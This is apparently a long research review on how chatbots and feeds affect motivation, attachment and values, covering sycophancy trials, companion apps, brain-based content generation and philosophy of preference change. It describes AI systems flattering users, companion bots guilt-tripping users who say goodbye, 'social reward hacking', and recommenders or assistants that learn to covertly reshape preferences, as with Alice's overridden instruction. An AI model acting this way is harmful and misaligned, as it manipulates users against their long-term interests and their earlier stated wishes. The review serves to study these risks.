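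In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic version. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. These reasons explain the preference without any need to invoke addiction. Because of this preference, offering users a choice of chatbot personalities may not reduce sycophancy.

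In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with others. The difference is small, and the team had planned the measure as exploratory. It is consistent with an argument by Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, that people who get used to conversation without friction may find human relationships harder to sustain. Their paper proposes a framework but reports no experiment.

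A four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), varied whether people used text or voice and what they talked about. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness could have led to heavier use. The dependence score also doesn't measure whether someone still enjoys the conversations.

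In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues used steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity, to make a chatbot more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning more or less inclined to present itself as a friend. Over four weeks, people found the relationship-seeking versions less appealing to talk to, while signs of attachment and people's intention to seek AI companionship grew. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting separating from liking.

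Of the chatbot experiments, this one comes closest to the pattern Berridge's theory predicts. But the result may have an ordinary explanation, since most things are less exciting in the fourth week than in the first, and people grow attached to friends whose company no longer thrills them. Attachment and stated intentions also differ from a cue-triggered urge, and the experiment didn't measure how hard people would work for another conversation. The trial gives little sign that the attachment benefited people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this trial among the longitudinal studies that found limited evidence of any change in well-being.

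*Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk et al., 2025) also proposes the term social reward hacking for an AI system's use of social cues to obtain short-term rewards, such as higher ratings or longer conversations, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Showing that a system has done this would require evidence about its training, its behaviour and the harm to users. For the GPT-4o update, there is at least partial evidence about training and behaviour. Nobody has published a measurement of the harm, and the update was available for only a few days.

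### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

Companion chatbots are chatbots that companies sell, or people use, as friends, partners or confidants. Users often say goodbye before leaving, and unlike a feed, the chatbot can reply in a way that keeps them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that some companion apps replied to goodbyes by trying to make the user feel guilty or by hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

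The multiple is large partly because the starting point is low, since people who have just said goodbye normally have little more to say. The reasons they stayed are more informative than the multiple. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the extra engagement to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

It is less clear whether they wanted to continue, in Berridge's sense. Curiosity about an unfinished hint draws a person towards a kind of reward. Anger is harder to explain as wanting, since a person may reply to a guilt-inducing message only to object to it. Others may reply because leaving without an answer feels rude. The experiments show that social pressure can keep someone in a conversation a little longer, but not that the person will feel drawn back the next day, and irritation might well drive users away.

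Similar appeals can appear when a person tries to leave for good. Character.AI, a platform for conversations with fictional and user-made personas, tells people who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love we shared" and their memories together, according to *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a University of British Columbia news release. The company wrote that message into the product, so it is evidence of deliberate design rather than of anything a model learned.

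### Reports of compulsive use

The same news release describes a study that Karen Shen, Dongwook Yoon and their colleagues presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. Some people spent their time in role play and fantasy worlds, some had become emotionally attached to a chatbot, and others couldn't stop asking chatbots questions. About 7 per cent of the posts involved sexual or romantic fulfilment.

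The team compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. People described being unable to stop thinking about a chatbot, feeling anxious when they tried to quit, and neglecting work or relationships. One reported chest pain when not chatting. Another kept deleting an app and downloading it again, and said that nothing else was exciting any more. This person still seems to have enjoyed the chats, so relapse does not necessarily involve wanting without liking.

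The Reddit posts are good evidence that some people experience their chatbot use as out of control, and they help researchers decide what to measure. Researchers can't use them to estimate how common the problem is, because the team chose posts in which people already suspected an addiction. People who post about a problem may also differ from those who keep it to themselves, and those who call themselves "addicted" may be describing their experience in terms from drug addiction.

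Yoon says that some researchers deny AI addiction is a real issue, and UBC acknowledges that it isn't yet a clinical diagnosis. As in the dispute over social media addiction, the symptoms can have several causes. A person who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day might be coping badly with loneliness without having a disorder specific to chatbots. In the study, loneliness was one contributor to compulsive use, and building real-world relationships helped people with emotional attachments the most. That seems to favour treating the loneliness, but it is equally consistent with a compulsion that fades once a better source of reward is available.

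Researchers could get better evidence by following a broad sample of new users for a year or more. They would need to record who tries to stop and fails, whether those people still enjoy the conversations, and whether the problem remains when their circumstances improve. A separate disorder would be a more plausible explanation if the problem appeared in people with no earlier loneliness, depression or other compulsive habits.

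### Companions and human contact

Surveys suggest that companion chatbots may harm users even without addiction. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a survey in *Nature Human Behaviour*, linked using chatbots for companionship to lower well-being. It compared people at a single point in time, so it couldn't show whether companion use makes people unhappy or unhappy people seek companions.

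In *Living with AI Companions*, the same group (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and about a year later reached 439 of them again, of whom 108 had stopped using the platform. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, and to disclose more about themselves. People who had first used chatbots mainly for companionship went on to use them more intensively.

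One would expect this if rewarding conversations raised the learned value of talking to a chatbot, but also if some people have a stronger and more lasting need for company. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't vary how rewarding the conversations are.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues estimate the size of this indirect path by multiplying its two steps:

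−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The units are standard deviations, so a person well above average in chatbot use would be only about one percentile lower in well-being by this route. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because the team measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone whose friends have moved away, for example, may turn to a chatbot afterwards. Nearly two thirds of the original participants didn't return for the follow-up, and their experiences may have differed.

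### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Researchers can establish the direction of causation by taking chatbots away from users. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

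Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for longer. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The group also reported seeing more people in person and feeling more social support. Emotional state and general well-being didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

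About 84 per cent of the participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of the topics in the conversations that the team collected. The likely explanation is that, without a chatbot, some people asked a relative for a recipe or talked through an idea with a colleague, and got some company along with the help. In the written responses, 7.7 per cent explicitly mentioned turning to people for something the participant would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42.3 per cent reported little or no change in their social lives.

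Such displacement doesn't require a chatbot to exploit the reward system. A washing machine could have the same effect on someone who used to meet neighbours at the launderette. The benefit also didn't depend on how many hours a day people had used AI. This counts somewhat against displacement too, since heavier users should have had more conversations to regain. The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people.

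One reason for caution about the result is that about 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, which had a much larger bonus to earn. Participants also knew what they had given up. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. If people misjudged their use in the direction they thought the experiment favoured, they might have misjudged their loneliness in the same way. The smaller number of people who shared records could also explain the mismatch.

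### Brain studies of chatbot use

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. It provides little evidence about how a chatbot's approval or a user's attachment to it affects the reward system, because scalp electrodes are poor at picking up signals from deep structures such as the nucleus accumbens, and writing an essay with a chatbot involves little approval or attachment.

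None of the experiments on sycophancy, farewells, companionship or abstention recorded brain activity, so they don't show that chatbots "hijack" dopamine. Researchers could begin to test that claim without a scanner by adapting the experiment in which people worked to earn time on TikTok. At the start and end of a month, participants would work to earn time with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, with and without a notification from it. They would also rate how much they enjoyed each conversation. If the agreeable chatbot's notifications made people work harder as their enjoyment fell, scanning the nucleus accumbens during those notifications would be worth the expense.

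## Using brain data and brain models to choose or generate content

The most direct way for software to use the reward system would be to predict how a picture or video affects it, then look for one with a stronger effect, instead of learning from clicks or ratings. Researchers have used this approach on brain areas that handle vision and language, and more recently on the amygdala, a deep structure involved in emotion and motivation.

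### How an encoding model works

An encoding model takes in content and predicts the brain activity that the content will cause. To build one, researchers show people many pictures or videos while recording their brains, usually with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. They also feed the content to a neural network that has already learned a task such as recognising objects. The network turns each item s into a list of numbers f(s), called features, and a regression finds the weights w that best convert those features into the recorded activity:

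predicted response = w · f(s)

The researchers then test the model on new content. They measure its accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Once the model works, a computer can search for content with a high predicted response. It can score a large collection of existing items and keep the best, or it can make new ones. The method in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) starts from an image of random noise. The computer works out how a small change to the image would affect the predicted response, then changes the image in the direction that raises it:

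s ← s + η × (slope of the predicted response at s)

where η sets the size of the step. After 2,500 steps, the noise has become an image that the model expects to excite the chosen region. Nobody has to lie in a scanner during the search, but someone does have to look at the finished image in one to show that the prediction was right.

### Visual cortex and language areas

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo generated and tested visual patterns intended to make neurons in monkeys fire strongly. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* describes the recordings, which came from V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in three macaques. The team modelled each recording site using the internal activity of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and used the models' predictions to generate the patterns. *Convolutional neural networks for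 vision neuroscience*, a review, reports that neurons in experiments of this kind responded as predicted.

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) recorded people's brain responses to 1,000 varied sentences. They used a GPT language model to build an encoding model that predicts these responses, then used it to find new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak ones. The new sentences had the intended effect in people whose data the team had not used to build the model. They found that the response depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was.

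These experiments support the claim that a machine can find inputs that produce a chosen brain response, even in new subjects. But V4 responds to features such as curves and textures, and the language areas respond to the work of reading a sentence. A strong response in either place doesn't mean the monkey wanted to see the pattern again or the reader enjoyed the sentence.

### Predicting responses to video

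Feeds consist largely of video, which combines pictures, sound and speech. Meta's TRIBE models process all three. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, which beat 262 other teams in a competition to predict the brain activity of four people watching films and television. Its average correlation was 0.215, only slightly higher than the runner-up's 0.210.

Meta announced the current version, TRIBE v2, in March 2026. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which was trained on about 450 hours of brain recordings from 25 people and tested on 695 others. Three existing networks extract features from the video, the soundtrack and the transcript. Another network combines these features over a 100-second window and predicts activity at about 20,000 points on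 the brain's surface, once a second.

TRIBE v2 predicts a group's average response better than an individual's. On the best recordings, its predictions correlated with the group average at nearly 0.4. A typical participant's recording matched that average about half as well, so the model was a better guide to how people in general would respond than one person's scan.

The model also covers eight deep regions, including the nucleus accumbens. Accuracy there was two to three times lower than in the cortex, though still better than chance in most of these regions. Fernandez's *TRIBE v2 Subcortical Head (Lahner)* is an add-on for deep regions, tuned to short clips, and its listed uses include "Make the brain watch reels." Outsiders can evidently adapt the model to this purpose, but that doesn't show that the add-on's predictions are accurate.

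More data may improve accuracy, since d'Ascoli and colleagues found no sign of a plateau as they added hours of recordings. A second obstacle, possibly harder to remove, is that dopamine neurons respond to prediction errors, which depend on what a person has come to expect. A model that receives only the last 100 seconds of content will predict the same response whether a person is watching a video for the first time or the hundredth. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't model people as agents.

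Researchers have already used the model to generate images. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes adjusting a still picture to raise the model's predicted response for each of seven visual targets. This tests whether the model has learned what those regions respond to most strongly, but doesn't show how a person's brain would respond to the pictures. The model also has limitations that would affect any search that uses it. To save memory, it averages the visual features across each frame, which discards information about where things are. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) notes that the model's developers never tested whether it reproduces the visual cortex's well-known map of positions in the field of view.

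### Images made for the amygdala

The amygdala has been a more common target than the nucleus accumbens. The amygdala responds to rewards, but also to threats and anything else that matters to an animal, so high activity there could mean a picture is frightening.

Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, used brain recordings from 20 people who had watched the film *500 Days of Summer*. Their models predicted activity in the amygdala with a correlation of only about 0.05, compared with 0.22 in the early visual cortex. The researchers then generated images intended to excite particular parts of the amygdala, but tested them only on the models.

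Low accuracy matters more when a computer searches for extremes. Suppose that a model has an accuracy of r across a set of pictures, and that it predicts a response z standard deviations above average for one of them. The measured response to that picture should on average be only

r × z

standard deviations above the mean. The highest predictions are partly the model's luckiest mistakes.

| Accuracy r | Measured response to a picture predicted to be 3 standard deviations above average |
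|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | 1.2 |

Generated images can do worse than this, because the search may produce an image unlike any the model learned from. To guard against this problem, *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) used one set of encoding models to guide the search and a separate set to check the results. Both sets were based on data from eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs in a scanner.

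Chen and colleagues started with 65 photographs predicted to have almost no effect on the amygdala and altered each one to raise or lower the predicted response. The images altered to raise it showed mostly human faces with strong expressions, such as wide smiles and open mouths, while those altered to lower it showed mainly buildings and vehicles. Six new people then viewed the altered images in a scanner, along with the original photographs and the natural photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses.

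The images designed to excite the amygdala produced clearly more activity than the neutral photographs they were made from. The images designed to quieten it produced less, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The generated images did no better than the best natural photographs, which the team had picked from 72,000. Smiling faces were already known to catch people's attention, and the experiment showed no sign of a supernormal stimulus like the gull chicks' striped rod.

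Tailoring images to individuals might give stronger results. When Chen and colleagues generated images for six areas of the visual cortex, the images made for one person resembled one another more than they resembled images made for other people. For the area that responds to faces, two people's images featured young children, while another person's showed groups of adults. Chen and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which images tailored to a person produced stronger responses in some visual areas than images designed for people in general. But tailoring requires a model of that person's brain, which a company can't obtain for someone who has never been scanned.

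### Small image changes that bias people

An automated search can find images that affect people even if nobody has recorded their brains. Tiny changes to a picture can make an image-recognition network confidently misidentify it. For example, a researcher can calculate changes that make the network label a picture of a vase as a cat, although a person still sees a vase. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes experiments at Google that tested whether such changes also affect people.

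The team made two altered versions of each picture. For example, one version of the vase made the network classify it as a cat, and the other made the network classify it as a truck. Participants saw both versions and were asked which looked more like a cat. They typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily, but they picked the "cat" version more than half the time. This held even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

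Elsayed and Mozer call the effect subtle and say it was reliably above 50 per cent, but don't say by how much. People were far less susceptible than the networks, which no longer recognised the vase. The full report, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), appeared in *Nature Communications*.

The earlier paper *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reached a more sceptical conclusion. It reports that people agreed only weakly with the networks' labels, and that their agreement varied widely between participants and images and fell almost to chance under stricter controls. Some of the agreement came from educated guesses based on features such as colour. The Google experiments are less open to that objection because participants compared two versions of the same picture, and the team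 ran further experiments to rule out other explanations. Comparing two versions can also reveal a bias too weak to change how anyone would label the picture.

The search used no data on how the participants, or anyone else, reacted to the altered pictures. It relied on networks that had learned to recognise objects, yet the changes it found nudged human judgement in the same direction as the networks' judgement. If a network learned what people find attractive, a similar search might find changes that make pictures more attractive. However, the participants were required to choose an answer to a question about cats, and a slight bias in such answers is very different from wanting to see more of something.

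### Brain predictions compared with engagement data

Predicted brain activity is useful to a company only if it helps predict behaviour. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps*, tested this on 48 popular YouTube videos. They ran the first minute of each video through the released TRIBE model to predict how strongly the cortex as a whole would respond in each second. They then compared this curve with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows the moments viewers return to.

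People often replay the opening of a video, and predicted brain activity often declines as a clip goes on, so the two can be correlated simply because both fall over time. After Sahu and Pandey removed the general trend over time, the average correlation between replays and predicted brain activity was 0.058, which was not significantly different from zero. The correlation between replays and the loudness of the soundtrack was similar, at 0.040. Predicted brain activity also did not distinguish videos with more views or likes from those with fewer, although all the videos were already popular, which makes such differences harder to detect.

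In a more flexible analysis, a program trained to predict replays from the pattern of activity across the cortex did no better than a control that used no brain data, only the average replay curve of the other videos. Both reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos not used to train the program. With a stricter correction for time, the program's predictions fitted a video's own replay graph no better than they fitted another video's.

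The data favoured "no relationship" by only about three to one, and a correlation of up to about 0.14 remains possible. The released model that Sahu and Pandey used covers only the surface of the brain, so they couldn't test the nucleus accumbens, the region whose activity had forecast crowdfunding results. They suggest that the model fails because it learns an average response and smooths away what makes each moment distinctive. That is plausible, but they had no scans of people watching these videos to check it against. Real cortical activity might have predicted replays no better, since people also replay a moment because they missed a word.

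Even an accurate model of the nucleus accumbens would lose information at two stages. In the Moscow restaurant study, measured activity in the ventral striatum had a correlation of 0.28 with the sales of a dish. Suppose that a model could predict that activity with a correlation of 0.4, about as well as TRIBE v2 predicts group responses in the cortex on its best recordings. If its predictions were related to sales only through the brain activity, their correlation with sales would be

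0.4 × 0.28 ≈ 0.11

which amounts to about 1 per cent of the variation. A model that learns from past sales skips the middle step.

Engagement data also take much less computing to collect. Sahu and Pandey needed 6 to 13 minutes of processing on a graphics chip for each one-minute clip. At ten minutes each, a million clips would take one chip 19 years, and large platforms hold far more than that. A faster program could reduce the processing time, but platforms already record each user's clicks and viewing time during normal use of the product. A company can also generate content without brain data, because the search that raises a predicted brain response works just as well on a model that predicts clicks.

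Brain data might still help with content that has no viewing history, although a platform can usually solve that problem by showing a new video to a few hundred people. It might also help with audiences unlike the platform's existing users, because forecasts based on activity in the nucleus accumbens held up better than forecasts based on volunteers' own choices when the new audience differed from the volunteers.

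No published experiment appears to have generated content based on its predicted effect on the reward system and then tested whether people chose it, watched it for longer or came back for more. Chen and colleagues' amygdala study comes closest, but its results concern brain activity rather than behaviour. Companies may have run such tests without publishing the results. A convincing test would use one generator to make two sets of videos, one optimised for predicted activity in the nucleus accumbens and the other for predicted viewing time, and offer both to people whose data had not been used to build either model. Unless people chose the first set more often, or kept returning to it over a longer period, the brain data would have added nothing useful beyond viewing times.

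## From changed motivation to changed values

If a product strengthens a want and the person comes to approve of that want, her values have changed as well as her motivation. People's wants and values change throughout their lives, mostly for harmless reasons, so anyone who claims that AI systems corrupt values needs a standard for telling bad changes from good ones.

### Having a desire and endorsing it

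The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered one standard in his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when a person wants a particular desire to move her to act. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work.

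Frankfurt compares two addicts who both want to take a drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to abstain. The other, whom he calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. According to notes from Pomona College, neither has free will in Frankfurt's sense, because the unwilling addict acts on a desire she would rather not act on, and the wanton has no preference for his actions to match.

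Someone who scrolls until one in the morning while wishing she would act on her desire to sleep resembles the unwilling addict. If the feed strengthened her desire to scroll, it did so against her values, and she has grounds for complaint. But suppose she stops minding after a year. Her actions now match what she wants to want, so she passes Frankfurt's test, even if the feed caused her to stop minding.

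Philosophers raised this problem long before recommender systems. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman who was brought up to believe that women should be subordinate to men, and who endorses her life when she reflects on it. Requiring her to critically examine the values behind that endorsement leads to an infinite regress, because the values she uses to examine them would need examining too.

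Frankfurt revised his account several times in response to such worries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later appealed to a person's satisfaction with her motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. This ends the regress, but a chatbot that soothes every doubt could produce that satisfaction. Endorsement is good evidence of what someone values now, but whether she came to value it in an acceptable way depends on how the change happened.

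### Can a feed manipulate people if nobody designed it to?

Manipulation is the usual name for an unacceptable way of changing someone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues characterise manipulation by AI systems through four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. One of their examples is a recommender that steers people into a long video series. Viewers who have lost interest keep watching to avoid feeling that they wasted the hours they already spent on it. A feed trained on viewing time might learn to do this without any engineer having planned it.

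The incentive is clear, because recommending the series increases the reward the system receives in training. Intent is harder to establish. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind, and they still hold its designers responsible. They discuss testing for intent by changing the effects of a system's actions and seeing whether the system adapts. If viewers began abandoning long series, a retrained feed would probably switch to something else that kept them watching. The test may be too easy to pass, because almost any regularly retrained recommender might seem to have intent, including one that only predicts the next click.

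Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. In this account, influence she knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. Most viewers know that software chooses their videos, but fewer would know that it favours series because people find them hard to abandon. Researchers can't simply ask viewers whether they noticed, because the question may lead viewers to say yes.

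Whether the feed harms the viewer depends on what it is compared with. One definition holds that an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. By that definition, the feed probably harmed a viewer who would otherwise have slept, but it did not harm one who would have watched something worse. Influence can also be the whole purpose of a product. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises is useless unless it changes what students believe. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that even hidden influence can have good results, as when more people register as organ donors because registration is the default.

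The imagined feed therefore has an incentive and is somewhat covert, but whether it has intent or causes harm is open to dispute. Something similar may already have happened on real platforms. Companies have had to deliberately demote clickbait and angry posts, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat as some evidence that ranking systems had learned to favour them. They acknowledge that such posts could also have succeeded because of how many there were and how they spread through networks. A system could manipulate people without anyone planning it, though an incentive alone doesn't show that it does. Whether the influence is harmful depends on whose preferences should count.

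### When earlier and later selves disagree

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) addresses that question with a mathematical model. An ordinary model of decision-making gives a person one fixed reward function, which scores everything an AI system does. This model gives her a reward function R_θ that depends on θ, her "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. The system's actions can change θ, and therefore the standard by which she judges those actions.

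In the paper's example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and scores being shown one at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then scores being shown one at +100. The table gives the result of showing him conspiracy theories three times.

| Whose preferences count | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
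| Bob before the change | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob after the change | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If leaving Bob alone scores 0, his earlier self wants the system to leave him alone, but his later self is glad it didn't. Judging each round by his preferences at the time favours converting him whenever there are at least three rounds, because the later rewards outweigh his initial objection. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that training recommenders on long-term engagement applies roughly this standard, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

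A reflective standard would use the preferences Bob would have if he knew the relevant facts, including how the system had changed him, and had time to think. Since the theories are false, a well-informed Bob would probably side with his earlier self. Suppose instead that the system had played him a kind of jazz that he hated until he had heard enough of it. The numbers could be the same, yet many people would trust the later Bob, who has learned to hear what is good in the music. As Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out, the same mathematical structure can describe both an influence that seems sinister and one that seems desirable.

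Reflection helps less when the earlier and later selves agree on the facts. In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that calming her worries works better than urging her to eat well. She ends up content and approves of what it did, although her earlier self would have been horrified. A reflective Alice would know the risks of her diet, but she would still have to decide how to weigh pleasure against health, and well-informed people disagree about that.

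Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI system and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the person as she is at each moment | Rewards changing her if the change pays off later |
| Satisfy the person she ends up as | Justifies any change that she comes to approve of |
| Satisfy the person she was at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make her later self miserable |
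| Satisfy the person she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her to do better than that |
| Satisfy her at each moment without altering how she would have changed | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Satisfy her now and ignore the future | Can still favour clickbait |
| Satisfy one version of her chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Act only if no version of her would prefer the system to do nothing | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

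The third objective can backfire. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into a life he would come to hate, and would then keep him there.

Their results suggest that no neutral judge can settle every such disagreement, even with complete knowledge of a person's preferences. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. The last objective in the table also helps identify the clearest cases. If someone objects to her scrolling before it becomes a problem, while she is doing it and years later, nobody has to choose between her past, present and future preferences. Changes that people come to welcome are harder to condemn, but they are also the changes that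 would show a system had altered their values.

### From repeated choices to preferences

Repetition alone can leave a person's wants and values in conflict for years. In the screen-time experiment that attributed 31 per cent of use to self-control problems, people voluntarily set limits on their own phones. Their behaviour had drifted from their values, but they seem to have kept those values. A person can end such a conflict by changing her behaviour or by deciding that the behaviour was worthwhile after all.

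Experiments on choice suggest how she might come to that decision. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and then rate all the products again. The second time, they rated the chosen product higher and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change and often explain it as a way of reducing the discomfort of giving something up.

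Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that the usual version of this experiment would produce the same result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a person's true liking is 5.5 for a toaster and 4.5 for a lamp, but her first ratings are slightly inaccurate and she gives both a 5. She will probably choose the toaster because she already likes it more. If her second ratings are more accurate, they will show a one-point gap that existed before she chose.

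Later experiments removed this flaw, for example by comparing people who chose before their second rating with people who chose after it. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman found that a real effect remained. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2012 that choices between holiday destinations still influenced people's ratings about three years later, provided they remembered choosing.

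The effect needs no external reward, since nobody paid participants to prefer one product. It might be weaker in a feed, where people swipe with little thought and may not remember what they chose. A preference for one holiday over another is also far from a value. Still, these experiments make it plausible that by influencing many small choices, a system could also influence what people later say they like.

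### Scores that replace richer aims

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a more direct route to changed values, which he calls value capture. A person begins with values that are rich and hard to put into words. She then enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to guide her decisions. For example, she might take up exercise for her health and end up pursuing a daily step count, or join Twitter to learn from people and have good conversations but end up writing for likes and retweets.

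The prediction-error learning rule suggests why numbers might have this power. A like count gives a clear reward within minutes, while better understanding of a subject may take months and has no clear moment of arrival. Actions that raise the count therefore receive many more updates than actions that serve the original aim. This would explain why the person pursues the score, but not why she would come to treat it as what matters, which value capture also requires.

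Nguyen argues from examples and doesn't measure how often value capture occurs. The nearest experimental evidence is about behaviour rather than values. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues found that Twitter users whose outrage had earned more likes and shares tended to express more of it later. Rewarding outrage on a simulated platform also led participants to express more of it, so social reward was at least part of the mechanism. These results don't show whether participants became angrier or only learned which posts get a response.

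The process can also spread beyond the people who receive the rewards. If outrage attracts likes, some users write more of it, the feed shows it to others, and newcomers conclude that this is how people talk about politics. They may adopt the norm without earning any likes themselves. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few individuals would miss much of this effect, as do trials in which one person leaves a platform.

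### Activities that lose their place

Values may also weaken when people stop doing the things that sustain them. Someone who gives up playing the violin to watch videos may find after a few years that music matters less to her, even if no system has made videos seem valuable.

Studies of which activities apps displace give this idea mixed support. Giving up ChatGPT for two weeks made people slightly less lonely, perhaps because the chatbot had replaced some human contact. But people who left Instagram spent the time on other apps. Neither experiment measured what participants considered worth doing.

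Losing a skill doesn't always affect a person's values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. They consider the loss of a skill disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgement. Someone who asks a chatbot whether each of their friends treats them well might weaken such a skill.

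Sharma and colleagues also argue that the effects can compound. A person who acts on a judgement that isn't really hers ends up in circumstances that reflect it. If she drops a friend on a chatbot's advice, the friend is no longer there to remind her why she valued the friendship. A brief influence could plausibly have lasting results this way, but the argument is not yet supported by measurements.

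### Feeds and political attitudes

The largest experiments on feeds measured political attitudes, which are closer to values than taste in videos. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of content, including more political posts. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings towards the other party did not change significantly.

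This result counts against the idea that engagement ranking quickly makes people more extreme. However, the participants had already used ranked feeds, often for years. Removing an influence doesn't necessarily undo its effects, so the experiment can't show how the feeds had already affected them.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used the platform more and shifted towards conservative positions on several current issues, such as the war in Ukraine. Those who moved the other way showed no comparable shift. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

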